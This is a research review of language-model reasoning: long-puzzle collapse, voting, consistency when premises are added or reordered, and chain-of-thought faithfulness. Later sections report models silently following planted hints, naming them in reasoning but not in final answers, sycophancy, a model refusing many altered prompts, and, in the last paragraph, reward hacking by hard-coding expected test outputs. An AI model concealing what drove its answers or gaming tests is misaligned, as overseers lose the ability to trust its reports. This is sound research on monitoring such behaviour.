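Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was almost perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they never succeeded. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

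Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called their paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* on BLOG@CACM.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limits, and quoted a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". The original test had also counted as failures some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution. In that puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river under rules about who may be together. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

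Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the algorithm. But a computer running the program carries out the 32,767 moves, so this test doesn't measure whether a model can carry them out itself.

Output limits don't explain the original failures. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate of about ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, which would only matter at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen's remaining explanation was that models stop early, before reaching the limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end (around move 40 of 255 with eight disks), which stopping early can't explain.

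They accepted the objection about River Crossing and dropped the impossible instances. The models had already been failing with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Accumulated errors are unlikely to explain failure on such a short solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

For the Tower of Hanoi, accumulated errors explain much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which predicts about 3% for nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed. A small, constant error rate per move can therefore cause a sudden drop in accuracy as disks are added. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that the models had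 the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to execute it. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

Later tests mostly confirmed the drop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No output reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that the original River Crossing test included impossible instances.

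Utsho and colleagues found sharp drops in performance with newer models, including one on the Tower of Hanoi. They treat an abrupt decline as a sign that models rely on rough heuristics, arguing that a real algorithm would degrade gradually. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that applied the right algorithm with a small error rate would also decline abruptly as disks were added.

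### A million moves by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model without reasoning training, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and a program passed that position to the next call.

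The program also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead required | If 99% of single answers are right | If 99.9% are right |
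|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, so the total computation grows in proportion to n × ln(n). Asking for many moves per call would take far more computation, because responses would count as votes for the same answer only if their whole sequences of moves matched.

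Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Two wrong votes on the same move were also more common than they would be if errors were independent. To reduce this, the program threw away answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in them.

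This is strong evidence that language models can take part in very long exact computations. But a conventional program controlled the sequence, stored the position and counted the votes, and the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Voting also selects the most common answer, which may not be a valid step.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

If a model is wrong more than half the time at some step, voting makes it wrong more often. When the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of those that require a lead of ten.

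In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, where a player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the best strategy and again called the model separately for each move. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but in the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves mostly differed between models, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

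The LEAD method first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the previous one. LEAD discards sequences that conflict with moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote over the remaining sequences. Looking ahead can expose a bad move because such a move soon leads to a contradiction.

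| Model and pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost all the 288-move puzzles but none of the 255-move ones. The same error rate at every step can't produce that pattern, because it would make the longer puzzles harder. LEAD solved both, but with Qwen3 on 14 pieces it did worse than simple voting.

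### Measurements on late-2026 models

Recent measurements of long tasks mostly involve models that use software tools. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%. Because the averages are geometric means, these rates match pⁿ by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the error rate was constant. The results do show how quickly a modest difference in per-segment reliability grows.

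*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on 77 long tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 tasks (41.6%). On tasks that involved rebuilding software, Astra's successful runs took a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for Sol. A model can therefore improve its chances of success by taking fewer steps as well as by making fewer mistakes per step.

The software around a model also affects how well it handles long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that simulate chains of physical events in 3D. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. When the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, its score fell much less.

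None of these tests measures how many inferences a model can write without a mistake. The running-sum task comes closer, but Sinha and colleagues' results for it don't cover models newer than GPT-5.

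## Whether conclusions stay consistent when premises or context change

Some tests of step-by-step reasoning keep the question the same and change its context. Researchers add an irrelevant sentence, reorder the premises, or show a model one of its own inferences in isolation. The rules of a classical rule-based system give it three properties that keep its conclusions the same under all of these changes.

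*Consistency* means that the system never derives both φ and ¬φ from a set of premises Γ that can all be true together. This follows from soundness, since φ and ¬φ would both have to be true in any situation where the premises are true. A sound program that derives "Sam is slow" from the three wumpus premises will never derive "Sam is not slow" from them.

*Monotonicity* means that if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ for any set of extra premises Δ. The old derivation still works because each of its lines is still a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If we add "Every wumpus is loud", we can still derive that Sam is slow.

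*Order independence* means that conclusions depend only on which premises are given. The same conclusions follow whether "Every yumpus is slow" comes first or last.

A sound symbolic program doesn't draw a false conclusion from true premises, though extra premises can slow its search, and Prolog can loop forever if its rules are in certain orders. In a language model, every token of the prompt can affect the probability of every later token. Training may make the effect of an irrelevant sentence too small to matter, but the design doesn't ensure this.

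### ProofGrid

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduce ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. The formal languages are small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks the results. The researchers tested 24 models released since late 2024.

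In one task, models had to prove 300 conclusions from premises made of meaningless letters. Each step had the form "p from p₁, …, pₙ", and a solver checked whether p followed. A step could cite at most five supporting statements. Before this limit, OpenAI's models tried to cite all the premises and jump straight to the conclusion.

| Model | Proofs written correctly | The same, without syntax repairs | Errors located in faulty proofs | Proofs in a Hilbert system |
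|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 67% | 88% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 49% | 64% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 36% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 75% | 14% |
| o3 | 22% | 19% | 52% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The last column covers a separate set of 200 mostly short problems. A Hilbert system has only modus ponens and a few axiom patterns, so even simple facts need awkward proofs. On 50 harder problems of this kind, Gemini 3.1 solved six, GPT-5.2 three and Gemini 3 Pro one, while the other five models solved none.

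Models often had a good strategy but carried it out badly. Seventy of the 300 problems were about colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour, although the premises contained only letters and logical symbols. Gemini 3.1 recognised this in more than a dozen cases. In one, it picked out four points that were all connected to each other, noted that three colours weren't enough, and planned a proof by cases. (The premises of that problem contradict each other, so everything follows from them. This is why the definition of consistency applies only to premises that can all be true.)

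In another proof, the same model inferred A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10. This is like inferring that Sam is a wumpus because every wumpus is a yumpus and Sam is a yumpus. The strongest models made logical errors on 0.9% (GPT-5.2) to 4.0% (GPT-5) of proof lines.

Some failures came from strategy. Every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems that require a hidden counting argument. In these problems, a contradiction appears only after combining many premises, each of which looks unproblematic on its own.

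### Inferences that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then tested whether nine of the strongest models could recognize their own invalid steps. They took one invalid step from each proof that contained any, 928 in total, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 and gave counterexamples. For example, GPT-5.2 had inferred A15 from "A16 or A15" in a proof. When given this inference alone, it gave the counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Each model's average difficulty rating was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

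The Epistemic Stability Index (ESI) turns these results into a score. If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects when it sees the step alone, then

ESI = 1 − ln(1 + γ × r) / ln(1 + γ)

The constant γ controls how heavily the index penalises small shares, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou set it to 5. The score is 1 if no proof contains such a step and 0 if every proof does.

| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Share of all 300 | ESI |
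|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

A proof by GPT-5.2 has a 19% chance of conflicting with the model's own judgments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40% because they interpret the index as a probability, but the index uses a logarithm, which makes small shares look larger.

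Models also score higher on the index when they don't attempt a proof. Since the models rejected every step they saw, r equals the share of proofs with a logical error, and an empty proof contains no errors. Because o3 often returned an empty proof, it has a higher index than Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude wrote twice as many correct proofs.

The 928 rejections are more informative than the index because they show that the models could judge these inferences correctly but didn't always do so while writing a long proof. A rule-based program can't have this problem, because it uses the same rule in both situations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that the inconsistency has an advantage, since a model may be able to find its own mistakes on a second reading.

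A second reading can also introduce mistakes. When models checked complete proofs, they wrongly rejected correct ones more often than they accepted faulty ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247. The researchers had added irrelevant supporting statements to some steps, which can't make a valid step invalid. They didn't test the same proofs without these statements, so it is unclear how many of the wrong rejections the additions caused.

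### Extra premises

Suppose a word problem says that Mia buys 12 pencils and 8 pens and that three of the pens are blue, then asks how many items she bought. The answer is 20 with or without the sentence about blue pens. According to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant sentences could substantially lower models' accuracy on school mathematics.

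In the best-known study of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions. The researchers took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. They also tested models on harder versions and versions with irrelevant clauses.

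In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, so their analysis allowed each original question to have its own difficulty. Only eight models then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which accounted for about half of the remaining cases. The evidence from names and numbers was therefore much too weak to support the general conclusion about reasoning. Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with irrelevant clauses, the ones that bear on monotonicity.

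For newer models, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added whole passages to the prompts of 11 existing tests. They tested every model with a random document, with an unrelated chat and with a misleading text written to resemble the question. These are the results on the 2025 AIME:

| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
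| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |

The exam has only 30 problems, so a drop of six or seven points means about two more wrong answers. But every model did worse with every kind of addition.

Lee and colleagues emphasise a drop of up to 80% across all 11 tests. This figure is misleading because it describes a small, eight-billion-parameter model and measures the drop in the harmonic mean of its scores, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The ordinary average of the same scores fell by about 45%.

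Irrelevant premises also cause errors in purely logical problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested open reasoning models on 2-SAT problems with added clauses about new variables, which had no effect on whether a solution existed. These clauses significantly lowered accuracy on three of the four kinds of problem.

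Written reasoning doesn't reliably keep a model's conclusions consistent when irrelevant or faulty information is added to the context. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested tool-using models on tasks that contained such information. In most settings, models that reasoned before answering were less robust than models that didn't. Their reasoning often failed to filter out the irrelevant information and sometimes included invented explanations that made it seem to fit.

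### Whether it can be right to withdraw a conclusion

One reply to these results is that monotonicity is the wrong standard for ordinary language. People rightly withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. They also expect others to mention things for a reason, so the sentence about blue pens might suggest that the question is about something other than the total.

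*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) gives a different standard, under which added information should never worsen a wholly rational reasoner's solution. A reasoner can meet this standard and still withdraw conclusions. The information about the penguin, for example, changes the answer and improves it. The additions in the tests above left the right answer unchanged but made models more likely to miss it.

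The reply is most convincing for a single sentence in a word problem, where a reader has to guess why the sentence is there. Even there, it justifies looking for a use for the blue pens, but not subtracting them from the total. It may also excuse some errors caused by the misleading texts, if a reader had reason to trust them. It does little to excuse errors caused by a random document, or by clauses about unrelated variables in a problem that is explicitly about logic.

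It also doesn't explain why models reject their own inferences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that people usually change their minds when they learn something new, and then give up their old view. The models received no new information between writing a step and rejecting it.

Cautious monotonicity, a weaker property, might be a fairer test of everyday reasoning. If a reasoner concludes both φ and ψ from some premises, adding ψ as a premise shouldn't make it withdraw φ. For example, someone who concludes that Tweety the bird flies and has feathers should still believe that Tweety flies after being told that Tweety has feathers. They could still drop that belief on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A model fails the test if it changes its answer because the prompt repeats something it had already concluded.

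### The order of premises

Order effects are harder to defend, since non-monotonic logics also normally ignore the order of premises. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, like "birds fly". On one type of inference, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

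*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports performance drops of more than 30% when premises were reordered. Models did best when the order matched the steps of the solution. People also prefer this order, but premise order affects them much less.

Open reasoning models still had this weakness in 2026. When Es-sebbani and colleagues shuffled the clauses of their 2-SAT problems, accuracy changed significantly on all four kinds of problem. It improved on one kind, possibly because adjacent clauses in the original order had led models to settle too early on a wrong structure.

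Written steps can reduce order effects, though. On another kind of problem, moving one important clause made no significant difference. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest this was because models often began by restating the problem as an unordered list of constraints.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on AIME problems altered in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the sentences, mixing in a second problem, or writing the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained each alteration that needed decoding. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. These averages suggest that some leading models had become much less sensitive to how a problem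 is presented, though they don't show the effect of sentence order alone.

A model's own reasoning can also become irrelevant context. When Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response, all five open models became less accurate on the last problem. In the models whose attention they measured, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. By contrast, a theorem prover can clear its memory between proofs.

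### Training for consistency

Lee and colleagues tried to make models more robust by rewarding them for identifying the useful information in a prompt, as well as for right answers. With unrelated chats in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's average score across 11 tests rose from 34.8 to 39.2 when they rewarded only right answers, and to 40.8 when they used both rewards.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect that two answers conflict. They would add a score C for pairs of related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the model's answers to them, y₁ and y₂:

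training objective = ordinary score + λ × average of C(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

C is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For order independence, x₂ could be x₁ with its premises shuffled, and C would be −1 if the answers differed. For monotonicity, x₂ could be x₁ with an extra premise, and C would be −1 if the model answered that a conclusion followed from x₁ but not from x₂. Pres and colleagues give sycophancy as one of their main examples, where a model changes its answer because the user has expressed an opinion.

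This score can be computed without knowing the right answer. But a model that always answers "it follows" would be perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary score in the objective. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. Even successful training would only make inconsistent answers less common, since it improves an average over the training examples.

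Someone would also have to decide which changes to a prompt should not change the answer. If the training pairs included the Tweety example with and without the sentence about penguins, training on the monotonicity score would teach the model to answer that Tweety flies even when the sentence is included.

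## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Reading a forward-chaining program's derivation explains its conclusion, because the derivation is the computation. A language model's chain of thought explains its answer in the same way only if people can read the chain, its steps are valid, it causes the answer, and it mentions everything that affected the answer. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false:

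| True of the chain | Not true of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can read it | Its steps are valid | "Sam is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a zumpus. Every zumpus is slow. So Sam is slow", when no premise mentions zumpuses |
| Its steps are valid | It causes the answer | The correct derivation about Sam, from a model that would have answered "True" whatever steps it had written |
| It causes the answer | It mentions everything that mattered | A list of evidence for option B, which the model wrote because the prompt said a professor favoured B |

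In the last example, the model would answer C if someone replaced the list with evidence for option C, so the list causes the answer. But a reader would never learn about the professor from the list. An invalid chain can also cause an answer, which is often wrong.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain reflects the process that produced the answer. It depends on whether the chain causes the answer and whether it leaves out anything important, and these need different tests.

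### Planted hints

To test whether a chain leaves something out, researchers have to know what influenced the answer, so they can plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how this method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed planted cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion, without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

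Young repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain included an acknowledgment of relying on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switches to the wrong option | Chains that acknowledged the hint |
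|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this option through unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate of disclosing hints was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was not clearly higher for larger models.

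These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in 2025. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same chains gave 82.6% overall and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. When Young only reordered the options to put the wrong one first, the models switched to it 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were unrelated to the hint, and their chains didn't mention it, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%.

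A model may acknowledge a hint in its chain but not in the final response shown to users. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option the hint suggested. The keywords appeared in the chain but not the final response in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used such words in 93% of its chains and in none of its final responses. Keywords are a rough measure, since a model can write "source" or "pattern" without referring to a hint.

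Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Changing a step

To test whether the steps cause the answer, which hint tests don't show, researchers change the chain and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models. They cut chains short, since an answer that stays the same didn't need the missing steps. They added mistakes, since an answer that depends on a step should change when the step does. They also paraphrased chains, which should make no difference if only the meaning matters. The influence of the chain varied greatly between tasks.

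Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether this variation had to do with difficulty. They took chains that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these results on school mathematics (GSM8K), academic knowledge (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

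| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Models followed the altered step more often on harder questions. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics but 64.5% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. The pattern also held within MMLU, where every question has the same format and the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts subject.

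A forward-chaining program would use every altered fact in its later steps, so wrong answers in this test are a sign that the model's answer depends on the written steps. On easy problems, Gemma mostly reached the right answer regardless of how the step was altered.

In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the kind of change to the text accounts for less than 1%. These figures understate how much the kind of change can matter. On the multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but other changes to the text did so only 18.6% of the time. Changing a step can show whether the calculation depends on it only if the step is relevant to the calculation.

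The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable than the distinction between right and wrong answers. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the model that classified the results, the share of errors it classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. Human reviewers also found that the scoring had marked some right answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. Their review of a random sample lowered the share of wrong answers on that benchmark from 44% to 24%, which is still higher than the 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

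Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave far fewer wrong answers (16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard) and seemed to correct errors more often. Its written steps may still have led to its right answers, because a correction is also a written step. Jia and Mu didn't test models with 70 billion or more parameters.

### When the test measures the answer line

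Some corruption tests make a model that just copies the stated answer appear to depend on the late steps of a solution. The worked solutions in GSM8K normally end with a sentence like "The answer is 24", and researchers who corrupt the last third of a solution usually corrupt this sentence too.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-3B answered 97% of questions correctly when it had a full solution to read, and 6% when it had only the question and had to answer directly. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. The usual interpretation is that the important computation happened near the end, but when Garcia removed the answer sentence from 300 solutions and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

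Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer sentences. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer:

| Reasoning | Answer sentence | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer sentence influenced the models' final answers far more than the reasoning did, but this effect was much weaker in some larger models. Given correct reasoning and a wrong answer sentence, Qwen2.5-32B still gave the right answer 94% of the time.

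In these experiments, models read finished solutions rather than writing their own. Garcia found that models settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of the chains they wrote themselves. A model could therefore depend on its steps when writing a solution, yet copy the answer sentence when reading a finished one.

Jia and Mu mostly avoid the problem because they delete everything after the altered step, including the answer sentence. But some of their changes insert a statement that a particular wrong option is right, which a model could also copy. Their results from changing numbers in arithmetic are less open to this objection.

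### Important steps and steps that look important

Changing a step tells researchers what happens when a chain contains something its author didn't write. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without changing them. They stopped a chain just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. Then they did the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

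A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the step. V is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is that chance after the model has also written a.

In a chain about a geometry problem, one step began, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and had almost no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. A later step considered an error in the coordinates of point A, which exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. A reader couldn't tell from the wording which step had changed the outcome.

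Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test met this threshold. They asked language models to pick out these steps from the text, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the steps. Even perfect judgment would score below 1, because the estimates of importance contain noise. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given this noise.

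Training judges on examples helped, but unevenly. In chains with wrong answers, trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the highest possible score. In chains with right answers, they scored at most 0.10 out of a possible 0.51 to 0.64. One reason may be that models often introduced a wrong answer in the last step, where it is easy to spot. The insights that led to right answers were much harder to find.

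A step with a low advantage can still contribute to the answer. If a model would write "Sam is a yumpus" in all 50 attempts, that step has an advantage of zero, even if the model uses it every time to conclude that Sam is slow. Du and colleagues make the same point about steps in evaluating a logical formula. Part of the gap between judged and measured importance therefore comes from how advantage is defined, since a reader could reasonably call such a step important.

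The same issue affects another of their conclusions. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. This does not show that the model had effectively solved the problems before it started writing, as Du and colleagues conclude, because a model that reliably solves a problem by writing would produce the same result.

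Their measure does support the finding about difficulty. Chains on the hard AIME problems almost always contained a consequential step, while chains on GSM8K did so less often. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's chains had a consequential step when the prompt contained no hint, but only 15% did when it contained one. The hint had largely settled the answer in advance. Hint tests miss this because a chain could openly mention the hint and still consist of steps that made no difference.

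### Blocking the path from prompt to answer

Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the chain or directly, because the answer's tokens can attend to both. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use this to define three properties of a chain C, with P for the prompt and A for the answer:

- *Sufficiency:* knowing C leaves little uncertainty about A, so H(A | C) is low.
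- *Completeness:* once we know C, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0. (This is unrelated to the completeness of a set of inference rules.)
- *Necessity:* changing C changes A.

A chain can be sufficient without being necessary if it states the right answer but the model would have given that answer anyway. The three properties aren't quite logically independent as defined, though Jia and colleagues say they are. A chain that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete, because I(P; A | C) can't be larger than H(A | C).

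For example, anyone who reads the list of evidence for option B can predict the answer, and learning about the professor wouldn't improve the prediction. The chain is complete by this definition because no information bypasses it, even though it omits the reason the model favoured B.

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's attention to the prompt or to the chain and compared the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

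direct effect of the prompt = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

need for the chain = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. If a chain is faithful, the direct effect should be small and the need for the chain should be large.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking the chain had less effect on Qwen3-8B. Jia and colleagues conclude that the effect of blocking is an unreliable measure of whether a model needs the chain, and they prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the vectors of the prompt and the chain. But acknowledging a hint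 is different from needing the chain, so the difference in ranking could be real.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, but rarely mentioned it. When only the tokens in the reasoning chain could directly change the model's parameters, the model mentioned the guess much more often.

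In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to write tables of the expected outputs instead of repairing the code. The same change in training made the chains much more likely to show this cheating, but didn't stop it.

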